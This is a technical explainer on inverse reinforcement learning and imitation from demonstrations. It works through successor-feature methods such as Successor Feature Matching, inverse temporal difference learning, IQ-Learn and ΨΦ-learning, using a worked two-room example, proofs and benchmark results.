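For rewards that are linear in the features, no one has to train the opponent. Among weight vectors of a fixed length, the one that most favours the expert points in the direction of the gap between the two sets of totals. Ho and colleagues used this fact in 2016, and Abbeel and Ng's simpler version of their own algorithm already sets the weights to a gap. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, combine it with learned successor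 features. Their algorithm uses the gap itself as the weight vector,

$$\hat w = \mu_E - \mu(\pi),$$

and recomputes it throughout training. The game remains, but the learner now calculates the opponent's move by subtraction.

Estimating $\mu_E$ only takes adding up the discounted features along the demonstrations. For $\mu(\pi)$, the learner could run its current policy many times from the start, but such estimates are very noisy when $\gamma$ is near 1. Jain and colleagues instead use stored transitions from all the policies the learner has tried. Write $\psi(s)$ for the successor features of the current policy in state $s$, averaged over its actions. Then

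$$\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s) - \gamma\,\psi(s')\big],$$

where the expectation is over transitions from $s$ to $s'$. Along one run, the first transition contributes $\psi(s_0) - \gamma\psi(s_1)$, the second, at weight $\gamma$, contributes $\gamma\psi(s_1) - \gamma^2\psi(s_2)$, and so on. Everything cancels except $\psi(s_0)$, whichever policy produced the run.

The terms cancel only if later transitions are weighted less, by the discount factor. If the learner samples uniformly from long runs, the result is closer to the average of $\psi$ over all stored states than to the average over starting states.

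The same successor features then improve the policy. Under the reward $\Phi^\top\hat w$, the value of an action is $\Psi(s,a)^\top\hat w$, so the learner needs no separate value network. It changes the policy in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log\pi(a|s)\;\Psi(s,a)^\top\hat w\big],$$

which makes an action more likely if its predicted features would help to close the gap.

If the features depend only on the state, this procedure does not use the expert's actions, so the learner can imitate from video or motion capture. However, such features can leave the expert's behaviour ambiguous, as in the two-room example, where three agents visited the rooms equally often but moved differently. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) also cautions that matching visits to states does not in general ensure similar behaviour.

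Jain and colleagues learn the features during training and acknowledge that they can't generally ensure these features can express the expert's reward. They tried six kinds of features. The most successful came from a forward-dynamics model, which learns features that, combined with the action, let it predict the next state.

### How well it imitates

The experiments used 10 tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which a simulated cheetah, four-legged robot or two-legged walker has to run, jump, stand and so on. The expert was an agent trained on the true reward. The learner saw one demonstration, without actions, and then practised for a million steps. Over 10 random seeds per task, Successor Feature Matching had a mean normalised return 16% higher than that of its competitors. Normalisation scales each return relative to the returns of a random policy and the expert.

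Successor Feature Matching had the highest return on six of the ten tasks. Its advantage was largest on the four-legged robot, where it scored 799 at jumping and the next best method scored 506. On the running cheetah, an adversarial method beat it by 782 to 649. Behavioural cloning, which did receive the expert's actions, scored only 35 on the walker's walking task, compared with 917 for Successor Feature Matching. Covariate shift is a severe problem for behavioural cloning with so little data.

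Jain and colleagues then replaced their reinforcement learning algorithm, TD7, with its weaker predecessor, TD3. The table shows the average return over the ten tasks for their method and two adversarial methods that also learn from states alone.

| Method | Average return with TD7 | Average return with TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor Feature Matching | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO (adversarial) | 676 | 562 |
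| Moment matching (adversarial) | 624 | 420 |

This is good evidence that the method is easier to train, although Jain and colleagues had to write their own state-only versions of both adversarial methods. The choice of features mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Forward-dynamics features averaged 810, adversarially trained features 731, and a fixed random network 553. Inverse-dynamics features, which help predict the action that links two states, did well on the walker but scored only 129 on the four-legged robot's walking task, where forward-dynamics features scored 760.

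Learning from one demonstration works much better than the theory guarantees. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations is $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ for $k$ features and a failure probability $\delta$. With 128 features, as in these tests, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a tolerance of 10 when the largest possible return is 100, the bound is nearly 220,000 demonstrations for 95% confidence. It is this large because it covers every environment and expert, including behaviour much more erratic than a steady gait. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an adversarial method that also needs very little data, learning from a single expert trajectory without actions.

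### Why the weights are not the expert's preferences

In the two-room world, take the three cumulants used earlier: starting a step in A, starting a step in B, and moving. From A, the demonstrator's totals are $(1.2, 0.8, 1.12)$. Successor Feature Matching would give three different learners these weights:

| Learner's policy | Learner's totals | Weights $\hat w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | (2, 0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.8, 1.12) |
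| Always end in B | (1, 1, 1) | (0.2, −0.2, 0.12) |
| Same as the demonstrator | (1.2, 0.8, 1.12) | (0, 0, 0) |

The vector $\hat w$ describes how the learner currently differs from the expert. The first learner gets a reward for being in B and a larger one for moving. The second goes to B too reliably, so its weights reward being in A, even though the expert's preferences are the same in both cases. Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, the weights are zero and every policy is optimal. $\hat w$ therefore contains the least information about the expert when the learner has succeeded.

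Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same gap but adds a fraction of it to $\theta$ at each gradient step, so the accumulated weights remain when the gap reaches zero. For the demonstrator in the two-room world, the causal version with a temperature of 1 and weights that start at zero ends at about $(-1.39, 1.39, 0)$. These weights favour B and neither reward nor penalise moving. A soft-optimal agent with this reward behaves exactly as the demonstrator does, although other rewards explain the behaviour equally well.

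Abbeel and Ng's weights are closer to describing the gap between the expert and the learner. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, on Arbital, describes them as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far. It may pick out something the expert cares about, as it seems to have done for the reckless driver, but it can also pick out any habit the learner hasn't yet copied.

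Knowing the expert's reward doesn't matter for imitation in an unchanged environment, but it does matter for predicting what the expert would do elsewhere. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of travel, also distinguishes matching observed paths from recovering preferences. Successor Feature Matching gives the observer a policy and its successor features, but no preference vector to use on a new road network.

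A reward can still be recovered without the loop. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a model of the expert's actions. Under soft-optimality, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the action shows how the action's value changes. They fit $Q$ to these slopes, estimate the part of $Q$ that depends only on the state, and subtract the discounted value of the next state to obtain a reward. In most of their tests, this was two to three times as fast as the fastest competing method. Inverse temporal difference learning (ITD) also recovers a reward without an opponent, by solving for the cumulants and preferences behind each demonstrator's successor features.

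### Learning without trying anything out

Successor Feature Matching needs no rewards, but the learner has to practise in the environment, which a hospital can't allow. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) adapts Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to a fixed set of records. For each candidate policy, a network learns the successor features from the expert's recorded transitions, so no one has to run the policy.

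These estimates are reliable only if the candidate policy stays near states that the expert visited. Lee and colleagues therefore start from a policy network trained to predict both the expert's action and the next state, and they use the same network to supply the features. On three standard control problems, their method came close to the expert's performance with about a tenth of the data that earlier batch IRL methods needed.

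They also applied it to the records of 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis, to learn what doctors aim for when they choose among five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. The learned policy chose the doctors' dose level 79% of the time, compared with 39% and 36% for two earlier IRL methods. But the starting policy, which used no inferred reward, agreed with the doctors 80% of the time, so the case for the reward rests on its interpretation. The reward penalised withholding the drugs when blood pressure was low, which clinical experts found sensible. This is encouraging, but reward weights that separate doctors from earlier candidate policies could look sensible without being the doctors' priorities.

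Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, make the reward independent of the learner. They learn the demonstrator's successor features $\Psi^E$ from recorded states and actions, and use the length of the vector as the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \lVert \Psi^E(s,a)\rVert.$$

An ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns only from stored data, then looks for a policy that maximises this reward. The demonstrator's frequent states and actions should have large successor features.

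With one feature for each combination of room and action, the rewards inferred from the demonstrator in the two-room world are 1.26 for staying in A, 1.31 for moving out of A, 1.73 for staying in B and 1.23 for moving out of B. The best policy under these rewards is to go to B and stay there, a more consistent version of what the demonstrator does. But moving out of A earns only 4% more than staying, although the demonstrator does it four times as often. Each reward is the length of a vector of discounted visits. The visits add up to 2 after every first action, so the length depends on how concentrated they are as well as on which actions are common, and a harmless habit can raise the reward as much as a goal can.

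Neural networks also tend to overestimate the reward of unfamiliar actions. To counter this, Azad and colleagues add noise to the demonstrated states and actions and train the network to assign less reward to the altered versions the further they are from the originals. This only helps near the demonstrations. The network may still overestimate rewards further away, so Azad and colleagues consider the method better suited to fixed data than to a learner that explores.

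On eight walking and hand-manipulation tasks, the learned reward worked about as well as the true one, but behavioural cloning was also competitive on most of them. The learned reward had a clearer advantage over cloning on harder robot tasks whose data contain no rewards. With the better of two offline algorithms, SR-Reward scored 71 at stacking cubes and 52 at turning a tap, while cloning scored 51 and 20.

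## How are cumulants and preferences recovered from demonstrations alone?

Filos and colleagues recover rewards with inverse temporal difference learning (ITD). ITD uses demonstrations from several agents to learn cumulants that all the agents share, along with successor features and a preference vector for each agent. Unlike Successor Feature Matching, it doesn't need to interact with the environment, and its preference vectors don't shrink to zero as learning succeeds. With a single demonstrator, ITD reduces to two standard supervised learning problems.

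### From a classifier to a reward

A classifier trained to predict a demonstrator's actions gives every action in a state a score, and the exponentials of the scores determine the predicted probabilities. A soft-optimal demonstrator's action values determine its real probabilities by the same formula. If the predictions are perfect and the temperature is 1, the scores must therefore equal the action values, apart from a number added to every action in a state, which cancels. Once the observer has these values, the Bellman equation gives a reward:

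$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where the expectation is over the next state $s'$ and the demonstrator's next action $a'$.

In the two-room world, the logarithms of the demonstrator's probabilities can serve as scores. They are $-0.22$ for an action that leads to B and $-1.61$ for one that leads to A. The average score of the next action is $0.8 \times (-0.22) + 0.2 \times (-1.61) = -0.50$ in either room, so the recovered reward is the score plus 0.25. The demonstrator would behave this way if its actual reward were 2.77 for each step that begins in B.

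| Room | Action | Actual reward | Actual Q | Classifier's score | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0 | 1.11 | −1.61 | −1.36 |
| A | move | 0 | 2.50 | −0.22 | 0.03 |
| B | stay | 2.77 | 5.27 | −0.22 | 0.03 |
| B | move | 2.77 | 3.88 | −1.61 | −1.36 |

In both rooms, the two actions differ by 1.39 in both score and actual value, as they should. But the recovered reward depends on where a step ends, while the actual reward depends on where it begins.

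*A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein, Piot and colleagues, 2013) proposed this route from a classifier to a reward and called it cascaded supervised IRL (CSI). Its second step applies what *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* calls a reversed Bellman equation. The observer usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so CSI computes the score minus the discounted next score for each recorded transition and fits a function of the state and action to the results. This regression averages over the next states. CSI works with any classifier that produces scores, and it finds the reward without solving a reinforcement learning problem.

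CSI assumes the expert always takes the best action. The data then show which action is best in a state but not by how much, so the gaps between scores depend on the choice of classifier. ITD assumes a soft-optimal demonstrator, so it can measure the gaps from how often the demonstrator takes each action.

If the observer already has suitable cumulants, only the preference vector has to be learned, and classification can also recover it. *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (Klein, 2013) describes SCIRL, an algorithm that estimates the expert's successor features and uses them as inputs to a linear classifier. Since $Q = \Psi^\top w$, the classifier's weights are the preferences.

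Expert records don't show what would have followed an action the expert avoided. Klein therefore multiplies the successor features of the expert's chosen action by $\gamma$ and uses the result for every other action, as if a mistake only delayed the expert by one step. Klein warns that this is probably a bad approximation when the expert can't recover from a mistake.

Klein tested SCIRL on a simulated motorway with an expert that favoured speed and avoided collisions and leaving the road. The longest set of demonstrations had 400 steps and covered only a small part of the 3,645 state-action pairs. An agent that optimised SCIRL's reward still did much better than a classifier that copied the expert's actions.

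### Several demonstrators, one set of cumulants

ITD starts without cumulants. Its input is a set of trajectories with agent labels but no rewards. It models agent $k$ as soft-optimal for an unknown task:

$$\pi^k(a|s) = \frac{\exp\big(\Psi^k(s,a)^\top w^k\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\Psi^k(s,a')^\top w^k\big)}.$$

The learner has one network for the cumulants $\Phi$ and one for each agent's successor features $\Psi^k$, and all of them share their first layers. Each $w^k$ is a single vector that stays the same across all of that agent's trajectories. The formula has no separate temperature, so the length of $w^k$ also has to account for how consistently the agent pursues its goal. One of the recorded agents in Filos and colleagues' experiments acted at random, and $w^k = 0$ fits such an agent perfectly.

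The first loss is for behavioural cloning. It is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the recorded actions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\Psi^k, w^k) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}^k}\big[\log \pi^k(a|s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}^k$ is agent $k$'s data. For the demonstrator in the two-room world, the lowest possible value is 0.50. If $\Psi$ were zero everywhere, the model would predict each action half the time and the loss would be 0.69. The cloning loss therefore prevents representation collapse.

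The second loss makes the cumulants consistent with the successor features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ITD}(\Phi, \Psi^k) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \Psi^k(s,a) - \Phi(s,a) - \gamma\, \bar\Psi^k(s',a') \big\rVert.$$

Here $(s,a,s',a')$ are two consecutive steps from agent $k$'s record. Apart from its sign, the quantity inside the bars is the temporal difference error $\delta$ used to train ordinary successor features. That training holds the cumulants fixed and adjusts $\Psi$ to agree with them. ITD runs this process backwards, adjusting the cumulants $\Phi$ to agree with $\Psi$, which the agent's behaviour has already constrained.

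The bar over the last $\Psi$ marks a stop-gradient: the learner treats this term as fixed, as in ordinary temporal difference learning. Here, the stop-gradient also preserves what was learned from the cloning loss. After the demonstrator moves from A to B, its next action scores $-0.22$ if it stays and $-1.61$ if it moves. No single value for moving out of A is consistent with both. Without the stop-gradient, the learner could reduce the error by bringing those two scores closer together, which would weaken the demonstrator's preference for staying in B.

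The ITD loss changes $\Psi^k(s,a)$ as well as $\Phi$ because the cloning loss only constrains the product $\Psi^{k\top}w^k$, which is one number for each state and action. With eight cumulants, this leaves most of $\Psi^k$ undetermined. The ITD loss adjusts the undetermined part so that the same $\Phi$ can fit every agent.

Filos and colleagues also add a sparsity penalty, 0.05 times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w^k$. It encourages each agent to use few cumulants, in the hope that each cumulant will represent a different thing in the environment. The penalty made ITD less sensitive to the number of cumulants but had little effect on its overall performance.

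Training repeats three steps until the computing budget runs out. The learner samples some trajectories, updates $\Psi^k$ and $w^k$ with a gradient step on the cloning loss (including the penalty on $w^k$), and then updates $\Phi$ and $\Psi^k$ with a gradient step on the ITD loss. After training, agent $k$'s inferred reward is $\Phi(s,a)^\top w^k$, and $\Psi^{k\top}w^k$ predicts the agent's actions.

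Suppose a second demonstrator in the two-room world ends its step in A with probability 0.8. A single cumulant, equal to 1 when a step ends in B, explains both demonstrators:

| Where the step ends | Φ | Ψ, first demonstrator | Ψ, second demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The preferences are $w^1 = 1.39$ and $w^2 = -1.39$. Each demonstrator has its own $\Psi$ because the two will visit B at different rates, but both columns give the same $\Phi$. For the first demonstrator, the average $\Psi$ of the next action is $0.8 \times 1.8 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. Subtracting half of that from 1.8 and 0.8 leaves 1 and 0. For the second, the average is 0.4, and subtracting half of it from 1.2 and 0.2 also leaves 1 and 0.

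The agents share cumulants, which are learned from all of their data. But each agent has its own network $\Psi^k$, so the model grows in proportion to the number of agents. Filos and colleagues suggest replacing these networks with a universal successor features approximator, which takes the task as an input.

ITD also treats the other agents as part of the environment, although human drivers choose their actions partly by predicting what other drivers will do. *MA-UITD* (2026) extends ITD by conditioning each agent's successor features on a belief about the other agents, averaging over what the agent expects them to do. It keeps the shared cumulants and individual preferences. Its cloning step trains the model to rate the recorded action above a sample of alternatives, which avoids summing over every possible action. Like ITD, it learns entirely from a fixed dataset.

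### Theorem 1

By Filos and colleagues' Theorem 1, when ITD minimises both losses, the reward it recovers for each agent is the true reward, rescaled, plus potential shaping. For the proof, let agent $k$ have true reward $R^k$, true action values $Q^k$ and temperature $\lambda$.

The cloning loss in a given state equals the entropy of the agent's true choice probabilities plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. At the minimum, the model's probabilities are therefore the agent's own:

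$$\frac{\exp\big(\Psi^k(s,a)^\top w^k\big)}{\hat Z(s)} = \frac{\exp\big(Q^k(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{Z(s)},$$

where $\hat Z(s)$ and $Z(s)$ are the sums that make the probabilities in a state add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$\Psi^k(s,a)^\top w^k = \frac{1}{\lambda} Q^k(s,a) + F^k(s), \qquad F^k(s) = \log \hat Z(s) - \log Z(s).$$

So the model's value is the true value, rescaled, plus a number that depends only on the state.

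Now suppose the cumulants satisfy the Bellman equation for this agent's successor features, which is what the ITD loss aims for:

$$\Phi(s,a) = \Psi^k(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi^k(s',a')\big].$$

Multiply both sides by $w^k$ and replace each $\Psi^{k\top}w^k$ with the expression above:

$$\Phi(s,a)^\top w^k = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(Q^k(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^k(s',a')\big]\Big) + F^k(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^k(s')\big].$$

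By the ordinary Bellman equation, the large bracket is the true reward, so

$$\Phi(s,a)^\top w^k = \frac{1}{\lambda} R^k(s,a) + F^k(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^k(s')\big].$$

The last two terms are potential shaping. Along any run, they add up to

$$F(s_0) - \gamma F(s_1) + \gamma F(s_1) - \gamma^2 F(s_2) + \dots = F(s_0),$$

whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, and dividing the reward by $\lambda$ doesn't change which policy is best. An optimal policy for the recovered reward is optimal for the true one, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved for potential shaping in 1999.

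For the first demonstrator, for example, subtracting the actual values from the classifier's scores gives $F(A) = -2.72$ and $F(B) = -5.49$. The actual reward for moving out of A is 0, so the recovered reward should be $0 - 2.72 + 0.5 \times 5.49 = 0.03$, which matches the table.

The observer can't recover the temperature either. An agent with reward $R$ and temperature 1 behaves exactly like one with reward $2R$ and temperature 2.

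### When the proof applies

The proof assumes that the cloning loss determines the probability of every action in every state. Even in the two-room world, the demonstrator has an 11% chance of never staying in A during its first ten visits. If it never does, the cloning loss keeps falling as the score for staying in A falls towards minus infinity, so the loss has no minimum. Early stopping and a network's limited flexibility keep the score finite, but its value then depends on the training procedure.

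The ITD loss has a similar gap because it only covers recorded steps. If no agent ever takes an action in some state, the network has to extrapolate $\Phi$ for that state and action from other data. Having several agents helps, since careful and reckless drivers' records cover different actions. But the cloning loss still provides little information about how much the careful driver dislikes the actions that only the reckless one takes.

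Filos and colleagues write the Bellman step of their proof with a single next state and action instead of an average over them. Taken literally, this requires $\Phi(s,a)$ to equal a quantity that varies from one visit to the next. For example, the single-sample reward for moving out of A is $-0.11$ when the demonstrator then stays in B and 0.58 when it moves again. The ITD loss can't be zero on both samples unless the demonstrator's scores change. The proof requires the average, 0.03, so the version above uses expectations.

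Whether training produces that average depends on the loss. The paper's formula uses the unsquared length of the error. With one cumulant, the median of the samples, here $-0.11$, minimizes this loss, whereas the average would minimize the squared error. Using the median is harmless in the two-room world, where it lowers all four recovered rewards by the same 0.14. But if the demonstrator were more predictable in one room than in the other, using the median would distort the reward in a way that potential shaping can't account for.

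The proof also assumes that a single $\Phi$ fits all the agents. It treats each agent separately, equating $\Phi$ with an expression that contains that agent's successor features, so these expressions must all agree. They can agree if every agent's true reward is a weighted sum of the same $d$ cumulants, because the true cumulants and successor features then satisfy all the equations. If $d$ is too small for this, the expressions may not agree.

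Suppose a third demonstrator moves with probability 0.8 from either room. No single cumulant can explain both this demonstrator and the one who heads for B, even with a different shaping for each. Two cumulants can, one for ending in B and one for moving. With only one, training would produce a compromise, and Theorem 1 wouldn't apply to it.

Filos and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Performance was poor with few cumulants and changed little beyond a moderate number. The researchers chose the smallest number that worked well, which was 4 in a small grid world and 64 in a video game.

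Theorem 1 describes an exact minimum and gives no error bound for finite data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) provides such a bound for a related method with a single demonstrator. The method starts from the logarithm of the fitted policy. Used as a reward, this logarithm already explains the behaviour if the agent's values include entropy bonuses. Every other reward that fits equally well differs from it by potential shaping. A series of regressions then estimates averages over next states and finds the shaping that satisfies a chosen convention, such as zero reward for one particular action.

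Their bound on the estimated values has one term for the classifier's error and one for the regressions' errors, both multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, small errors in predicting actions could become errors 100 times as large in the values used to compute the reward. The bound also requires the data to cover the actions involved.

### Learning the value function directly

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the reversed Bellman equation to simplify the game between a reward and a policy that adversarial imitation methods play. They include entropy bonuses in the values, so that

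$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

Each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward, and it also determines a soft-optimal policy. The learner can therefore search for one function instead of training a reward and a policy against each other. Its objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\phi(r(s,a))\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big],$$

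where the first expectation is over the expert's states and actions and the second over starting states. The first term favours high rewards for what the expert did, and the second keeps down the value that an agent could get by any behaviour. One choice of $\phi$ is $\phi(x) = x - x^2/4\alpha$, which penalises large rewards. Over tables of values, the objective is concave, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a poor local maximum.

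With one demonstration and practice in the environment, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the next best method. It can also learn from fixed data alone.

If $Q$ is set to the logarithms of the first demonstrator's probabilities, $V$ is zero in both rooms, and the formula gives rewards of $-0.22$ for ending in B and $-1.61$ for ending in A. Both are 0.25 lower than the rewards ITD would recover from the same $Q$, because ITD leaves out the entropy bonus. The difference is constant here, but in general the recovered rewards depend on which Bellman equation describes the demonstrator. IQ-Learn recovers a reward for one demonstrator, so it doesn't separate shared cumulants from individual preferences. Garg and colleagues also acknowledge that its rewards depend on the environment's transitions, which makes them hard to use in a different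 environment.

### Tests of ITD

Filos and colleagues tested ITD offline in three environments. In Roundabout, cars take the first or second exit, and the learner sees the positions and speeds of its own car and the three nearest others. CoinGrid is a seven-by-seven grid with coloured coins, where the demonstrators are trained agents that prefer different colours. FruitBot is a video game in which an agent must steer past walls and collect some objects while avoiding others, seeing only the screen image.

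To test each inferred reward, a new reinforcement learning agent was trained on it, and the agent's return was measured under the true reward. A score of 1 is the return of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) also infers a reward, while behavioural cloning and SQIL learn a policy directly. SQIL trains an agent with a reward of 1 for demonstrated actions and 0 for its own. The table shows the mean and standard error over three runs.

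| Method | Roundabout | CoinGrid | FruitBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITD | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.35 ± 0.04 |
| GAIL | 0.77 ± 0.07 | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.37 ± 0.02 |
| SQIL | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.05 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

ITD's lead in Roundabout is convincing. In CoinGrid it had the highest mean, but its lead over GAIL is about the size of the standard errors, and three runs are too few to show whether the difference is real. In FruitBot the methods are hardly distinguishable, and all of them achieved less than 40% of the return possible with the true reward. Unlike ITD, the three competing methods received labels for the task behind each demonstration, but ITD's agent labels may carry much of the same information.

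Filos and colleagues also measured how well ITD predicts actions by training it on 80% of the Roundabout demonstrations and testing it on the rest. Its predictions were right a little over 80% of the time, about the same as behavioural cloning, so the extra structure of cumulants and preferences didn't improve predictions on fixed data. Accuracy rose only with ΨΦ-learning, which combines ITD with the learner's own experience of rewards.

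The CoinGrid cumulants are easier to interpret than the returns. Filos and colleagues used four and plotted the value of each on every square of the grid. The first was most active at red coins, the second at green coins and the third at yellow coins. The fourth also responded to yellow. A weighted sum of these cumulants can express a preference for or against any of the colours, and ITD learned them without receiving a reward or a list of the objects that matter. The evidence comes from visually inspecting plots from one simple environment, where the designers had made colour the only thing the agents cared about.

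### Why a high return doesn't identify the reward

The returns measure whether an inferred reward leads to good behaviour, but many incorrect rewards do too. In the two-room world, an agent trained on the true reward (2.77 for each step that begins in B) and one trained on the recovered reward would both go to B, stay there and score 1. By Theorem 1, the same is true of every potential shaping of the true reward, as long as the agent learns an optimal policy and the environment stays the same. A low score doesn't show that the inferred reward is wrong either, because the new agent may have learned badly from a good reward.

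When the true reward is known, the recovered reward can be compared with it directly, but the comparison has to allow for shaping. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore compare the differences between action values in the same state, which shaping doesn't affect. They ran their method and maximum-entropy IRL 100 times in small grid worlds, giving both methods the true transition probabilities. In a four-by-four grid, both methods' estimates of these differences had correlations of at least 0.99 with the true values. In an eight-by-eight grid, van der Laan and colleagues' method had less than a tenth of the error of maximum-entropy IRL.

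Garg and colleagues compare the rewards themselves and report a correlation of 0.99 between IQ-Learn's rewards and the true ones on a simulated hopping robot. A high correlation is stronger evidence than a high return, but a low one wouldn't have shown that the inferred reward failed to explain the behaviour. In the two-room world, for example, the correlation between the actual and recovered rewards is exactly zero over the four combinations of room and action.

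## What does the learner's own experience of rewards add?

With ITD, an observer can't tell whether a demonstrator gets its reward for beginning steps in room B or for ending them there. Two older methods add information by letting the learner collect its own rewards, though it still doesn't see the demonstrator's. In ΨΦ-learning (pronounced "Sci-Fi"), which Filos and colleagues introduced together with ITD in 2021, the learner practises its own task while it watches other agents pursue theirs. In BASIS, from *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022), the learner practises many tasks first and watches a demonstrator afterwards.

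### What an observed reward can settle

In the two-room world, a single cumulant for ending a step in B explained both the demonstrator who heads for B and the one who heads for A. A cumulant equal to 1 when a step begins in B explains them equally well, with a preference of 2.77 for the first demonstrator and −2.77 for the second, and more demonstrations wouldn't favour either explanation.

Suppose a learner practises in the same rooms and receives a reward of 1 for every step that begins in B. It receives 1 when it moves from B to A, but the cumulant for ending in B is 0 on that step, so no weight on it can produce the reward. The cumulant for beginning in B, with a weight of 1, predicts every reward correctly. If the learner has to share a single cumulant with the demonstrators, it must use this one, and its estimates of their preferences become 2.77 and −2.77.

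That is the right answer for the first demonstrator, but only because its actual reward has the same form as the learner's. If the demonstrator were instead rewarded for ending in B, the learner would reach the same conclusion and be wrong. Observed rewards help to explain other agents only to the extent that the cumulants are actually shared. A learner with two cumulants could use one for its own reward and the other for the demonstrators, and its rewards would then provide no information about theirs.

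### How ΨΦ-learning works

The learner has its own successor features $\Psi^{\text{ego}}$ and preferences $w^{\text{ego}}$. It shares the cumulants $\Phi$ with all the demonstrators, whose successor features and preferences come from ITD. A reward loss connects the cumulants to the rewards it receives:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\Phi, w^{\text{ego}}) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lvert \Phi(s,a)^\top w^{\text{ego}} - r \big\rvert.$$

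Before each action, the learner fits $w^{\text{ego}}$ to its stored rewards while holding $\Phi$ fixed. Filos and colleagues treat this as a least-squares problem. In its usual form, the solution is

$$\hat w = \Big(\sum \Phi\Phi^\top\Big)^{-1} \sum \Phi\, r,$$

where the sums run over the stored steps. For example, suppose the three cumulants in the two-room world are beginning in A, beginning in B, and moving. The learner stays in B and receives 0, moves out of B and receives −0.5, then stays in A and receives 1. These three steps give three equations, and the only solution is $w = (1, 0, -0.5)$. If the learner had only ever stayed in B, it would know the second weight and nothing about the other two, so it matters which steps come with a reward.

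*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) describes the same calculation, for agents pretrained to pursue many reward functions, as projecting the reward function onto the span of the features. The projection loses any part of the reward function that the features can't express, however many rewards the agent sees.

Once the learner has $w^{\text{ego}}$, it chooses its action by GPI over its own policy and every demonstrator's. It can therefore copy how one driver overtakes without heading for that driver's destination. To avoid overestimating values, Filos and colleagues train an ensemble of two successor-feature networks and have the learner act on pessimistic estimates.

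Two losses train the learner's own successor features. The first, ordinary Q-learning, moves $\Psi^{\text{ego}}(s,a)^\top w^{\text{ego}}$ towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This lets the learner solve its task by trial and error even if no demonstrator helps. But it constrains only the product of $\Psi^{\text{ego}}$ and $w^{\text{ego}}$, which isn't enough if the preferences later change. The second loss therefore makes each component of $\Psi^{\text{ego}}$ consistent with the corresponding cumulant. It uses the next action the learner actually took, so the two losses are fully compatible only when that action was also the best.

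The learner can collect demonstrations while it practises. In the motorway tests, it recorded the states and actions of the five nearest cars at every time step, and ITD kept updating the shared cumulants from these records.

### How much can borrowing cost?

Filos and colleagues' Theorem 2 bounds the learner's loss when it uses GPI over the demonstrators' policies instead of the best policy for its own task. Let $w'$ be the learner's preferences and $w_j$ those of demonstrator $j$. Suppose that a weighted sum of the cumulants approximates every agent's reward to within $\delta_r$, and that the estimated successor features are within $\delta_\Psi$ of the true ones. Then, in every state and for every action,

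$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w'-w_j\rVert + 2\delta_r + \lVert w'\rVert\,\delta_\Psi + \frac{\delta_r}{1-\gamma}\Big].$$

The term with $\min_j \lVert w'-w_j\rVert$ measures how far the learner's task is from the nearest demonstrator's. Any policy's value changes by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the reward. The multiplier includes a 2 because moving from the demonstrator's task to the learner's can lower the value of the demonstrator's best policy by up to this amount and also raise the value of the learner's best policy by up to the same amount.

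The bound includes the term $2\delta_r$ because it compares preference vectors instead of rewards. The learner's reward and the demonstrator's can each differ from their weighted sums by up to $\delta_r$, so the two rewards can differ by up to $2\delta_r$ more than the weighted sums do.

The last two terms come from errors in estimating the value of the demonstrators' policies. An error in $\Psi$ is scaled by the length of $w'$ because the learner multiplies the two. An error in the reward recurs at every future step, so it grows by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ before the multiplier in front applies.

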